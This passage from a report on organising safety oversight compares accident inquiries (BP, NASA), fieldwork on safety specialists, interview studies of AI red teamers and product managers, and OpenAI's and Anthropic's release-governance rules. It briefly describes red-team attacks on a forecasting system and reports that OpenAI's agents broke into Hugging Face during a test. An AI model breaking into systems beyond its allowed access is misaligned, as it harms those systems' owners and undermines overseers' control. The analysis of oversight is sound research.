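An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 in 2010. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who wrote a book about each disaster, thinks BP's decentralised organisation contributed to both. The engineers who were supposed to prevent major accidents worked under business unit managers, who were responsible for profits and costs. A warning could therefore get no further than a manager whose unit would have to pay for acting on it.

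In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Hopkins argues that an organisation's culture, meaning how its people habitually do things, depends on who sets their goals, judges their work and decides their promotion. If a refinery's safety engineer reports to a chief engineer at headquarters, she can insist on an expensive repair without risking her career. Once enough engineers do so, the refinery's managers come to expect it, and the culture changes. Companies often respond to accidents by trying to improve their safety culture through training and messages from leaders, but Hopkins thinks they should change reporting lines first.

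Hopkins recommends that engineers report through a central line to an executive who answers to the chief executive and has no responsibility for production. The engineers can still work at the refinery or on the rig. BP adopted much of this after Deepwater Horizon. It created a central safety and operational risk function that had its own specialists inside the operating units and the power to intervene in the units' work.

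Boeing's experience supports only part of this argument. The FAA's panel credited structural change with reducing opportunities for retaliation. But four years after Boeing had moved its engineers under the chief engineer, many employees still did not know about the company's safety culture efforts, and many doubted that its new safety management system would last. Hopkins could reply that Boeing had left the wrong people with some control over pay, or that habits take longer to change. The panel quoted the psychologist James Reason's view that a safety culture emerges gradually from practical measures.

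As in the bank studies, cause and effect are also hard to separate, because leaders who care about safety may create both the central reporting line and the better culture. Two accidents at one company are not enough evidence to tell whether the reporting line or the culture came first.

### Woods's four requirements

David Woods, an American researcher on human error who advised the Columbia Board, proposed that a safety organisation needs four qualities. He presented them to the US Senate in 2003 and developed them in *How to Design a Safety Organization* (2006).

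| Requirement | Meaning | How it failed at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Safety staff can challenge senior managers' assumptions about risk | The shuttle programme funded the people who checked it |
| Involved | They take part in ordinary decisions while those decisions are still open | Nobody invited them to the teleconference before Challenger's launch |
| Informed | They know how people actually do the work and where it is going wrong | They could not do their own detailed analysis of Columbia's foam strike |
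| Informative | They give leaders warnings that change how those leaders see the risk | Top managers never learned of formal warnings against flying with the booster's O-ring problem |

Independent safety staff find it harder to stay involved and informed, because people learn how a project really works by taking part in it. But safety staff who take part, like embedded specialists, may come to see the project's risks much as the engineers do, and they have to oppose colleagues they depend on when they object. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board feared that quality inspectors at Kennedy would become too "familiar" with the operations they checked.

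NASA had both problems at once. Its safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the Board found that the specialists who analyse hazards across a whole system worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little effect on design. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar combination in a 1990 article on Challenger. She wrote that NASA's internal safety units depended on the organisation they were meant to control, while the outside panel was too far from the work to discover what mattered.

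Woods proposed giving safety staff their own budget and authority, and involving them in a limited set of everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and judging whether a system is ready. BP's central function takes a similar approach by posting specialists to its sites. An AI developer could place a safety specialist with the engineers who build training environments, while a separate safety department decides her pay and promotion. She would still face the social pressure, and the trusted agents in Dulac and colleagues' study illustrate why the protection has to cover the people who gather the information as well as their seniors.

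### Vaughan's objection and the missing comparisons

The Rogers Commission found that the decision to launch Challenger was based on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, and that key managers had not been told about safety problems. It also concluded that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the problem with the booster joint as an acceptable flight risk. Many readers concluded that managers under pressure had broken the rules.

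Vaughan expected to find misconduct when she studied the original documents for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), but she found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures for deciding whether to launch. After earlier flights returned with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers had analysed the damage, judged it acceptable and recorded their reasons. Each decision made the next one easier to justify, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers could not produce the kind of temperature data NASA normally required, so their warning looked weak to managers applying the usual standard.

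Vaughan's account weakens the claim that a stronger safety department would have prevented the Challenger accident. Safety engineers with the same training and standards as everyone else might have accepted the same analysis. On this view, independence helps only if safety staff also think differently from the engineers they check, or can require the product side to prove that a launch is safe. The Columbia Board, which consulted Vaughan, thought NASA had wrongly made its engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger.

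Rule-following does not explain everything that happened before the Challenger accident, though. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall had placed formal launch constraints on six successive flights because of O-ring damage without telling the programme's managers, although NASA's rules required it to. A safety office with its own access to those records could have told the managers about the constraints, even if its engineers had agreed with Marshall about the risk.

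Hindsight makes such failures look more obvious than they were. By 2003 NASA was tracking 5,396 shuttle hazards. It classed 4,222 of them as able to destroy the shuttle and its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of those. Investigators already knew that foam had caused the accident, but even a fully independent safety department would have had to pick it out from thousands of other hazards beforehand.

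Inquiries also start from organisations that have failed. NASA flew 87 missions between the two accidents with much the same safety arrangements, and every crew came home. Other organisations may have equally weak safety departments and never have a disaster for anyone to investigate. If so, the weaknesses at NASA could be common in large organisations, and finding them before an accident would be little evidence that they caused it. But disasters are rare even where the danger is serious, so a long run of successes is not strong evidence that an arrangement is sound.

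The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also examined organisations with better records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its technical authority was separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The non-profit Aerospace Corporation independently checked rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches.

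These comparisons support independent safety departments, but the Board chose the organisations because they were successful. They also differed from NASA in training, budgets and technology, and the military and commercial launches may have used rockets of different designs and ages. A better test would select similar organisations whose safety departments had different amounts of power, before anyone knew which would have an accident, and then compare their accident records.

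## Fieldwork and interviews with safety staff

Unlike accident investigators, who study organisations that have already failed, fieldworkers spend months or years among people doing their ordinary jobs. They can see how safety specialists succeed or fail in getting busy colleagues to follow instructions. The most detailed fieldwork on this question comes from laboratories, banks and hospitals, while research on AI companies relies mainly on interviews.

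### Specialists and the people they cannot command

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two groups of safety specialists at a large research university in the eastern United States, health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers, who oversaw biological materials. Both groups trained researchers, arranged licences, inspected laboratories and had the formal authority to give orders. Huising collected data over two years from 71 laboratories that both groups supervised.

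The health physicists kept the menial work of handling contaminated materials, which Huising calls "scut work" after the hospital slang, although it needed none of their expertise. This work regularly took them into the laboratories, where they learned how each one worked and got to know the people in it. They could then judge when to accommodate a researcher and when to be strict. The biosafety officers outsourced their everyday menial work and met researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions.

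The difference began to matter after federal environmental inspectors visited the university. They found no major violations, but were alarmed that nobody could explain how the university kept its laboratories within the rules. The university agreed to build a management system that would move daily responsibility from the specialists to the academic departments. The system also let managers hear researchers' complaints. Researchers had grumbled among themselves about both groups, but they complained to managers only about the biosafety officers, who eventually lost control of their area of work.

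Huising concludes that the health physicists had produced "relational authority", the ability to get people to comply voluntarily. The two groups had the same employer and the same clients, so neither factor can explain the difference. The inspection did not single out either group, because it had mostly concerned chemicals. But the study covers only one university, and scientists may be more willing to take advice about radiation than about biological materials they handle every day.

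Her account of why such advice is hard to give also applies outside laboratories. Patients choose their doctor, benefit from the advice and can go elsewhere. The scientists, by contrast, had not chosen their safety officers, and following the officers' advice solved the university's problem but slowed the scientists' own work. The officers also depended on the scientists, because the scientists' cooperation showed managers that the officers were worth having. Safety specialists at an AI developer have much the same relationship with the engineers who train a model.

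The health physicists' routine work gave them the access their influence depended on. This complicates the prediction of strategic contingencies theory that routine work weakens a department because someone else could do it. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer might be repairing faulty training environments or sorting a monitor's false alarms. A safety team that hands such work to contractors saves time but may lose its best reason to talk to engineers every day.

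Specialists may not always need years to build such relationships. In *Rapid Relationality*, DiBenigno (2020) used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to examine how experts in low-power, peripheral roles win regular cooperation from line managers, who run an organisation's core work. As her title suggests, she traces the experts' influence to relationships that form quickly. This is compatible with Lachman's finding that departments gain power slowly, because one specialist can win over one manager without changing her department's standing.

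Experts can gain influence through the tools they make. For *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) spent five years studying risk managers at two UK-based banks. They recorded how the risk managers built personal connections with decision makers, and how they adopted, used and reworked tools, which the researchers call toolmaking. Toolmaking mattered in some of the risk managers' activities but not in others. The researchers argue that experts inside a company compete for decision makers' attention by offering useful information, and that earlier research relied too heavily on organisational structure and personal ties to explain experts' influence.

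If a risk manager builds a simple model for estimating losses and lenders start using it to prepare their proposals, her judgement about what counts as a loss affects each proposal before she sees it. A safety team might have similar influence if it builds tests that engineers choose to run on every saved copy of an AI model.

Safety staff also have to decide whether to share such tools and knowledge freely. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, based on research in 12 Italian hospitals, examines specialists such as quality managers, who often work between executives and professional staff. It identifies two ways they gain lasting influence. Some share what they know and connect different groups. Others keep their knowledge opaque and act as consultants in a narrow field, rather like Crozier's maintenance workers. The first approach suggests that safety staff can teach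 engineers what they know without losing influence, at least if they also act as go-betweens.

### Interviews at companies that build or use AI

Interview studies of "responsible AI" work became more common around 2020, and three of the earlier ones shaped later research. Rakova and colleagues (2021) stressed that a company's responsible-AI policies take effect only if it aligns its structure with daily practice. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, described professional ethicists who struggled to get attention before launches, to express ethics in numbers and to keep their contacts when teams reorganised, and who took a personal risk when they raised concerns. Widder and colleagues (2023) found that software engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince.

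More recent studies look at people who work closer to a product's release. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed red teamers, who attack a model or try to provoke harmful output so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who decide what a product team works on and when its work is ready for customers. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, spoke to a wider range of staff at companies that use AI in their main business. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers research published from 2019 to August 2025.

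| Study | Participants | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 17 interviews with red teamers and people in closely related jobs | Technology companies, testing contractors, universities and government projects in China |
| Smith and colleagues, interviews | 25 product managers, from junior staff to directors | United States, 80% in the technology industry |
| Smith and colleagues, survey | 303 people in product-management jobs | Mostly the United States, United Kingdom and Canada, in industries from IT to manufacturing and retail |
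| McCormack and colleagues | 15 interviews, one of them with a trust and safety specialist | Ireland and the United Kingdom, most often at software companies |
| Deng and colleagues | Review of 161 studies, 106 of which used interviews | Mostly Western countries; only nine studies included participants from Asia |

This literature also contains some signs of improvement. Deng and colleagues report that before about 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a keen individual or followed a public scandal. Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular procedures and company-wide steering committees. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had come to treat AI ethics as more important. But the recent studies, like the early ones, still find that companies give this work low priority.

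### Arriving after the decisions

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after the company had built the software, and four described red teaming that began just before release. By then, fixing a serious fault may mean rebuilding part of the system and missing the release date. Managers therefore have a reason to dislike serious findings, while they welcome small ones that engineers can still fix easily.

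One red teamer tested a weather-forecasting system. His team first made it produce invented disaster warnings with some entertaining details, which the company's leaders thought might be useful for promotion on social media. The team then got into the underlying system and switched off sensors that fed it. The blue team, which defended the system, could not fix the weakness, which lay in the system's basic design. The leaders wanted the blue team to win, and they told the red team to stop its attacks. The red teamer described the leaders as "furious".

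Another red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the blue team should win to avoid trouble later. At a company making an app for trying on clothes and make-up, early results did not meet the standard for release on Apple's App Store. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

These accounts come from one side of each dispute, and the managers might have described the disputes differently. But together they show why Woods wanted safety staff to take part while decisions are still open. A red team that arrives late can be free to look for any fault but have little chance of finding one that still affects the decision.

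Starting late also limits what safety staff can learn. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies mostly consulted users after settling a product's main features, so users could point out faults but not influence the design. Some teams in studies from 2024 and 2025 did consider bias while still defining the problem a model should solve, which shows that companies can start earlier.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, but one participant in their interviews said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Several participants both found weaknesses and helped to fix them, which probably speeds up repairs but may encourage the same habits. A developer could reduce this problem by having insiders test a model during training and then, before release, bringing in people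 who have never seen it.

### Work that does little for a career

A product manager whom Smith and colleagues call Jae said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Jae worried that colleagues were releasing AI features that nobody tracked or could audit, but wanted a promotion and could not get one without a launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this conflict when a company can measure launches more easily than safety. The interviews also show that people notice the conflict and resent it.

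In many of the studies in the review, practitioners said that colleagues avoided responsible-AI work because other projects offered more resources. Companies assigned software engineers and data scientists to model development first, which left few for testing. People who stayed in responsible-AI work often took on tasks outside their own jobs, which many studies link to burnout. Startups had even less time and money for this work than large technology companies.

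As a result, junior people can end up checking the work of senior ones. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests a practical reason why red teams lose arguments. A new graduate who finds a flaw in a system's design must convince its designers, some of whom may later decide whether to hire her.

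Red teamers may also have to look at violent or pornographic output and label it to train automatic filters. Most of the companies in the study gave them no formal psychological support. One participant said that managers at one company thought AI-generated pornography was harming the men who reviewed it and gradually gave the task to women, whom they considered less likely to resign. She was one of only two women in the study, so her account doesn't establish an industry-wide pattern. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research by Widder and colleagues, though, in which companies treated AI ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often gave them to women.

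Menial work helped Huising's health physicists, so its low status cannot be the whole problem. The difference may be where people do it. The health physicists did theirs in the laboratories, in front of the scientists whose cooperation they needed. A red teamer who labels images in a separate office has no such contact with the engineers who benefit from the labels, and they may not know who made them.

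### What companies count

Companies tell their staff what matters partly through the targets they set. A product manager identified as Jack told Smith and colleagues that everyone's targets were about "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed". He thought leaders had to tell employees that the company would also measure them on responsibility. Ali and colleagues had earlier found that metrics also caused difficulty for ethicists, who had to express their work in numbers before anyone would take it seriously.

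Including safety work in employees' performance targets can help sustain it. In some recent studies in the review, good documentation for model evaluations had become one of these targets, and employees kept producing it even though the work was laborious. Earlier studies found that such documentation was informal and seldom rewarded.

But a target can also narrow the work to whatever is being counted. Ren and colleagues interviewed one expert whose job had been to write prompts for a government chatbot and see whether it repeated any word from a list of four to five thousand sensitive words. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords to monitor, and their discussions did not go beyond it. In both cases, staff could meet their target without asking whether the system might hurt someone with words that were not on the list.

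Companies may also do only enough to avoid their regulator's attention. An engineer at an online shopping company said that it put shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said it was content to be the second least compliant company in its industry, as long as it was not the least. She believed that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience. Her reasoning depends on regulators pursuing only the worst offender, so it might no longer hold if they checked companies at random.

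A company in the study that was testing a psychological therapy chatbot behaved differently. It arranged for a counsellor to contact test users who showed signs of distress. Its engineer said the company saw this as a duty because those people were helping it test the system.

### Relying on a friendly product manager

When targets leave out safety, staff have to persuade others to give them time and money. According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the study by Ali and colleagues, professional ethicists spent much of their time negotiating with product managers. The ethicists argued that ethical changes would also improve the product, and asked to join projects earlier. This can work well with a sympathetic manager, but it doesn't oblige the next manager to cooperate, so the ethicist has to start again if a reorganisation moves the sympathetic one elsewhere.

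It also works best for changes that improve the product. A product manager has an obvious reason to fix a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone attack a power station, since few customers would notice the difference.

Ethicists and engineers describe product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is released. The product managers in Smith and colleagues' interviews saw themselves more as guardrails, upholding standards that their superiors had set. Many could take small steps on their own authority, such as keeping private data out of a model or asking a supplier how it trained one. Audits, bias tests and red teaming needed staff and money that the managers did not control.

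The survey results fit this account. About 47 per cent of respondents had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, but only 25 per cent had audited an AI tool and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, the kind of work that red teams do. A fifth had taken none of the eight precautions listed. Respondents who reported committed leaders, company principles or a policy on generative AI were more likely to have taken each precaution. Clear incentives were significantly associated with six of the eight. The exceptions were protecting privacy and making systems more transparent, both of which require few resources.

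Smith and colleagues write that a company policy on generative AI made adversarial testing about 14 times more likely. This figure, the largest in the survey, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences in likelihood. If 5 per cent of people without such a policy did the testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43 per cent of people with one did, or between eight and nine times the share. The difference is still large, but it does not show that the policy came first. A company that already runs a red team is also likely to write a policy that mentions it.

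Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and the rest included marketers, designers and engineers. Many use AI tools at work rather than build models, so the survey is better evidence of how ordinary companies adopt AI than of how a developer decides to release it.

Safety staff can also get support without befriending a product manager. In several studies in the review, companies took explainability seriously once customers asked for it. Staff also pointed to existing or expected regulation, which made otherwise optional work necessary for doing business. Many practitioners argued that responsible AI would protect the company's reputation and profits, but some found that this argument produced only superficial changes. It also gives a company a reason to stop supporting safety work that becomes unprofitable.

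A red teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues described raising his team's standing by making a tool. The team needed large amounts of convincing false information to test a model but found little online. He used ChatGPT to turn each good example into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method. Eventually, he said, the red team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team. This is his own account of his success, but it resembles the toolmaking that Hall, Mikes and Millo observed at the banks. Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated testing but did not rely on the ready-made tools available.

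### Responsibility that nobody holds

Smith and colleagues found that some product managers did nothing about responsible AI because they believed another team was handling it. Most of these managers worked at larger, more specialised companies. One, whom the researchers call Peter, said there were so many teams and so much bureaucracy before a launch that he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". The more visible a company's safety department is, the more reasonable this assumption may seem to people outside it.

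People at several levels of a company may each believe that someone above them decides on ethical questions. Engineers and designers think the product manager does, and the product manager thinks senior managers do, if anyone raises the question with them. Each may be acting sensibly given what they know, yet nobody may have examined the finished product and judged it safe. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents failed in a similar way.

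Uncertainty about the task makes this worse. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 77 per cent of respondents said they or their team lacked clarity about what responsible use of AI looks like. This was the most common difficulty, ahead of a lack of resources or tools (46 per cent) and a lack of incentives (37 per cent). People who do not know what a proper check involves will also find it hard to notice that nobody has done one.

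McCormack and colleagues heard similar accounts from a different group of workers. Ten of their 15 participants described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Thirteen thought that companies were rushing to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. Ten said they had to trust, without proof, that outside suppliers were following the rules. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off a company's compliance. Such pressure would weaken a law that let developers choose their own auditors.

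Responsibility can also be unclear between companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may not see how another business's customers use it, and that business may not know how the model was trained. Deng and colleagues cite researchers who call this limit on what each party can see an "accountability horizon". A product manager in Smith and colleagues' study complained that he could not tell what biases or values had gone into the models he used. A leading AI developer has the information about training but may not know where its model ends up.

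The obvious remedy is to name one responsible person, and this worked for some of the AI agents. But Smith and colleagues warn against giving product teams responsibility without clear roles and matching incentives. They would prefer a shared sense of responsibility, and cite a 2022 study by Sloane and Zakrzewski of German startups, where ethical practices succeeded when people treated them as both an individual and a collective duty. Those companies, however, could draw on German traditions of group decision making, which gave employees an established way to settle disagreements. Without one, people who share responsibility may each rely on someone else to act.

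### Who could say no

Very few people in these studies could stop a release. The ethicists had to persuade product managers, who looked to their superiors for direction. The red teamers could show that a system was unsafe, but their managers could tell them to stop. Some companies have set up review boards for AI projects, but Deng and colleagues report that these are still rare and often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

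The studies also contain little information about refusals. Smith and colleagues mention delaying a product as an example of an action that needs a company's backing, but the eight precautions in their survey do not include it. The survey therefore does not show how many respondents had ever held back a launch, or what happened to those who did. The interviews do not measure how often a warning changed a product without a formal refusal, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider a better measure of authority.

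Several product managers described the effect of a leader's attitude. One, whom the researchers call Arjun, said that when leaders make it clear that they expect caution, others feel free to "say the thing they're worried about". This agrees with Nembhard and Edmondson's survey of intensive care units. It also means that an employee whose formal rights haven't changed might speak up under one chief executive and keep quiet under the next.

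### Who took part, and who did not

The AI studies rely almost entirely on what people said about their own work. Only three of the 161 studies in the review used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Huising's study shows what interviews alone might miss. Scientists complained about both groups of safety specialists, so a researcher who had only asked the scientists for their opinions could have concluded that the two groups were equally unpopular and equally weak.

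The participants were also volunteers. Ren and colleagues found theirs through social networks and asked them to suggest others, while McCormack and colleagues used their own professional contacts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews may have attracted people particularly interested in responsible AI. Such people probably notice neglect more readily than their colleagues, and may describe it as more widespread than it is.

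Researchers' dependence on companies could bias the results the other way. A large technology company in California sent Smith and colleagues' invitation to its employees and partners, with a promise that it would not see the data. Google funded the research. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft Research. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and the findings are unflattering to the industry. But researchers need companies' goodwill to reach their staff, and employees may be careful about what they say when the invitation comes from their employer.

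In the review, more than 120 studies report that companies gave responsible-AI work a low priority, but some of these studies may have interviewed people at the same few companies. Researchers also tend to ask about obstacles, so they are more likely to hear about them.

The most serious gap is at the leading AI developers. Deng and colleagues note that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that most of the research up to August 2025 concerned older kinds of AI. These developers may well differ from the companies in the existing studies. Many safety staff at the leading developers are researchers who help train the models, and in 2026 Anthropic let its security team direct much of the company's work, which few of the people interviewed in these studies would have expected. But the leading developers also release models quickly and compete fiercely,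 so the pressure to launch could be at least as strong as at the companies already studied.

A study like Huising's could be done at one of these companies if it had two safety teams that deal with the same engineers, one that works beside them every day and one that sees them mainly before a launch. A researcher could follow both teams for a year and record whose advice the engineers took, whose they ignored and which team they complained about to management. The company would have to let the researcher publish the findings.

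## Who decides on a release, according to company policies and the law

Few of the people in the interview studies could stop a release, and some assumed that someone else had approved it. In their frontier safety frameworks, the leading AI developers give more detail about who decides, naming the officers and committees that deal with a dangerous model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the exact wording now has legal consequences.

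The frameworks differ in how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk governance was one of its four dimensions. The table below covers six developers. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft describe frameworks published in 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

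| Company | Who evaluates | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Route for a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal teams, with outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release needs them | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee can review decisions | Any employee can report a suspected violation; no set route for an evaluator whom leaders overrule |
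| Anthropic | Internal teams; outside reviewers for some risk reports | Staff who write the reports; no separate advisory committee named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together (2025 text) | No specific power disclosed; the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors | Anonymous reports of noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Internal teams, with some outside testing | Staff who prepare the safety case | Internal governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
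| Meta | Internal teams and outside experts | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A "leadership team", members not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Internal teams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; "risk owners" handle particular risks | Not disclosed | Employees may take urgent concerns to government agencies |
| Microsoft | Internal teams and outside experts | Staff who document the tests and safeguards | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | General board oversight; no specific power disclosed | Existing channels for reporting concerns, with an anonymous option |

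None of the six gives the people who run the tests the right to stop a launch. On the safety side, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to having a veto, but that officer is a senior executive, not an evaluator.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, and can ask specialists to test the model further. A second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI asks the group to keep these requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

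The group approves the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm and has the final say on whether an unclear case falls under the framework, but it only advises on the release itself. The chief executive or a designated person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk. OpenAI adds that leaders can decide without the group and that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice.

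Leaders also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, but that the new framework did not name the group's members. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were hard to keep track of even from inside the company, saying "I could never really tell what we had promised". If other staff were also unsure of the rules, they would have found it hard to appeal to them.

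OpenAI's leaders can also change the framework that restrains them. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it would on a release. One provision allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions would slow a race among developers to weaken safeguards, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

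The board's power is worded most strongly. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. In 2024 OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the committee and made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). But the committee can act only on what it knows. It receives "visibility into processes", and the framework does not oblige the chief executive to tell it each time leaders reject the advisers' recommendation.

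### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI's board also has duties that the company cannot change on its own. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI accepted certain conditions.

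OpenAI's safety committee now belongs to the nonprofit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes its "authority to oversee and review" the company's safety and security practices, which sounds advisory. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) interprets the conditions as also giving the nonprofit approval rights over safety decisions, "including the power to halt the release of a model". The group had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, so it had little reason to present the result favorably. If its interpretation is right, the nonprofit can veto a release, but the directors who hold that power meet only occasionally and depend on the company for information.

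Another condition, in the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), requires the business's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. This gives unusual protection to a director who wants to delay a profitable model. But the mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is broad enough that a director who favours a launch can argue that people will benefit from having the model sooner.

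Only the nonprofit appoints and removes the directors of the business, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. But when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Delaware therefore required at least two nonprofit directors, including the safety committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year. Two such directors can question the others' decisions but cannot outvote them. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

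### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

The framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called it "the foundation" in May 2026, when it published a separate document to show how it complied with Californian and European rules. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and in August the company found that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

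At that level the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became so capable, but it announced a revision only in August, after Astra had come close to the threshold or crossed it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

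OpenAI has also added rules outside the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The activity therefore stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that defeated the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing. The rule covers work in progress, not launches, and "expected to" is weaker than "must".

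On 18 November OpenAI announced that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also states that the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework every covered release goes to that group. The new wording may be a loose summary, or it may mean that the group now sees fewer cases.

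It has also become harder to tell from the framework who does the evaluations. The framework refers to "our team", but OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

### Anthropic's two signatures and its Trust

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. The chief executive and the officer together decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

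A joint decision gives the officer something close to a veto, because the chief executive needs a second signature. An adviser at OpenAI has no comparable power. But the protection depends on who holds the post. In 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. An officer of that rank is hard to ignore, but he is also responsible for the research, which is the conflict Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about.

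Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. The list of changes in Anthropic (2026) does not mention a new decision maker, though it summarises the complete rewrite in a few lines. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models, along with a "roadmap" of safety goals.

The April revision lets the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. These changes keep the trustees better informed and prevent managers from picking a friendly reviewer. The Trust still cannot stop a release, but it can influence one indirectly through the directors it elects.

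The rewrite also changed what Anthropic promises to do when its safeguards are not ready. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development in that case, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the online debate that followed *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed over whether the old policy had ever meant pausing even if competitors did not. One pointed to an early description of such policies, in which a company would delay development "if needed", with no exception for cases where rivals carried on. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Under that wording, a safety team can ask leaders to pause but cannot appeal to a duty to do so.

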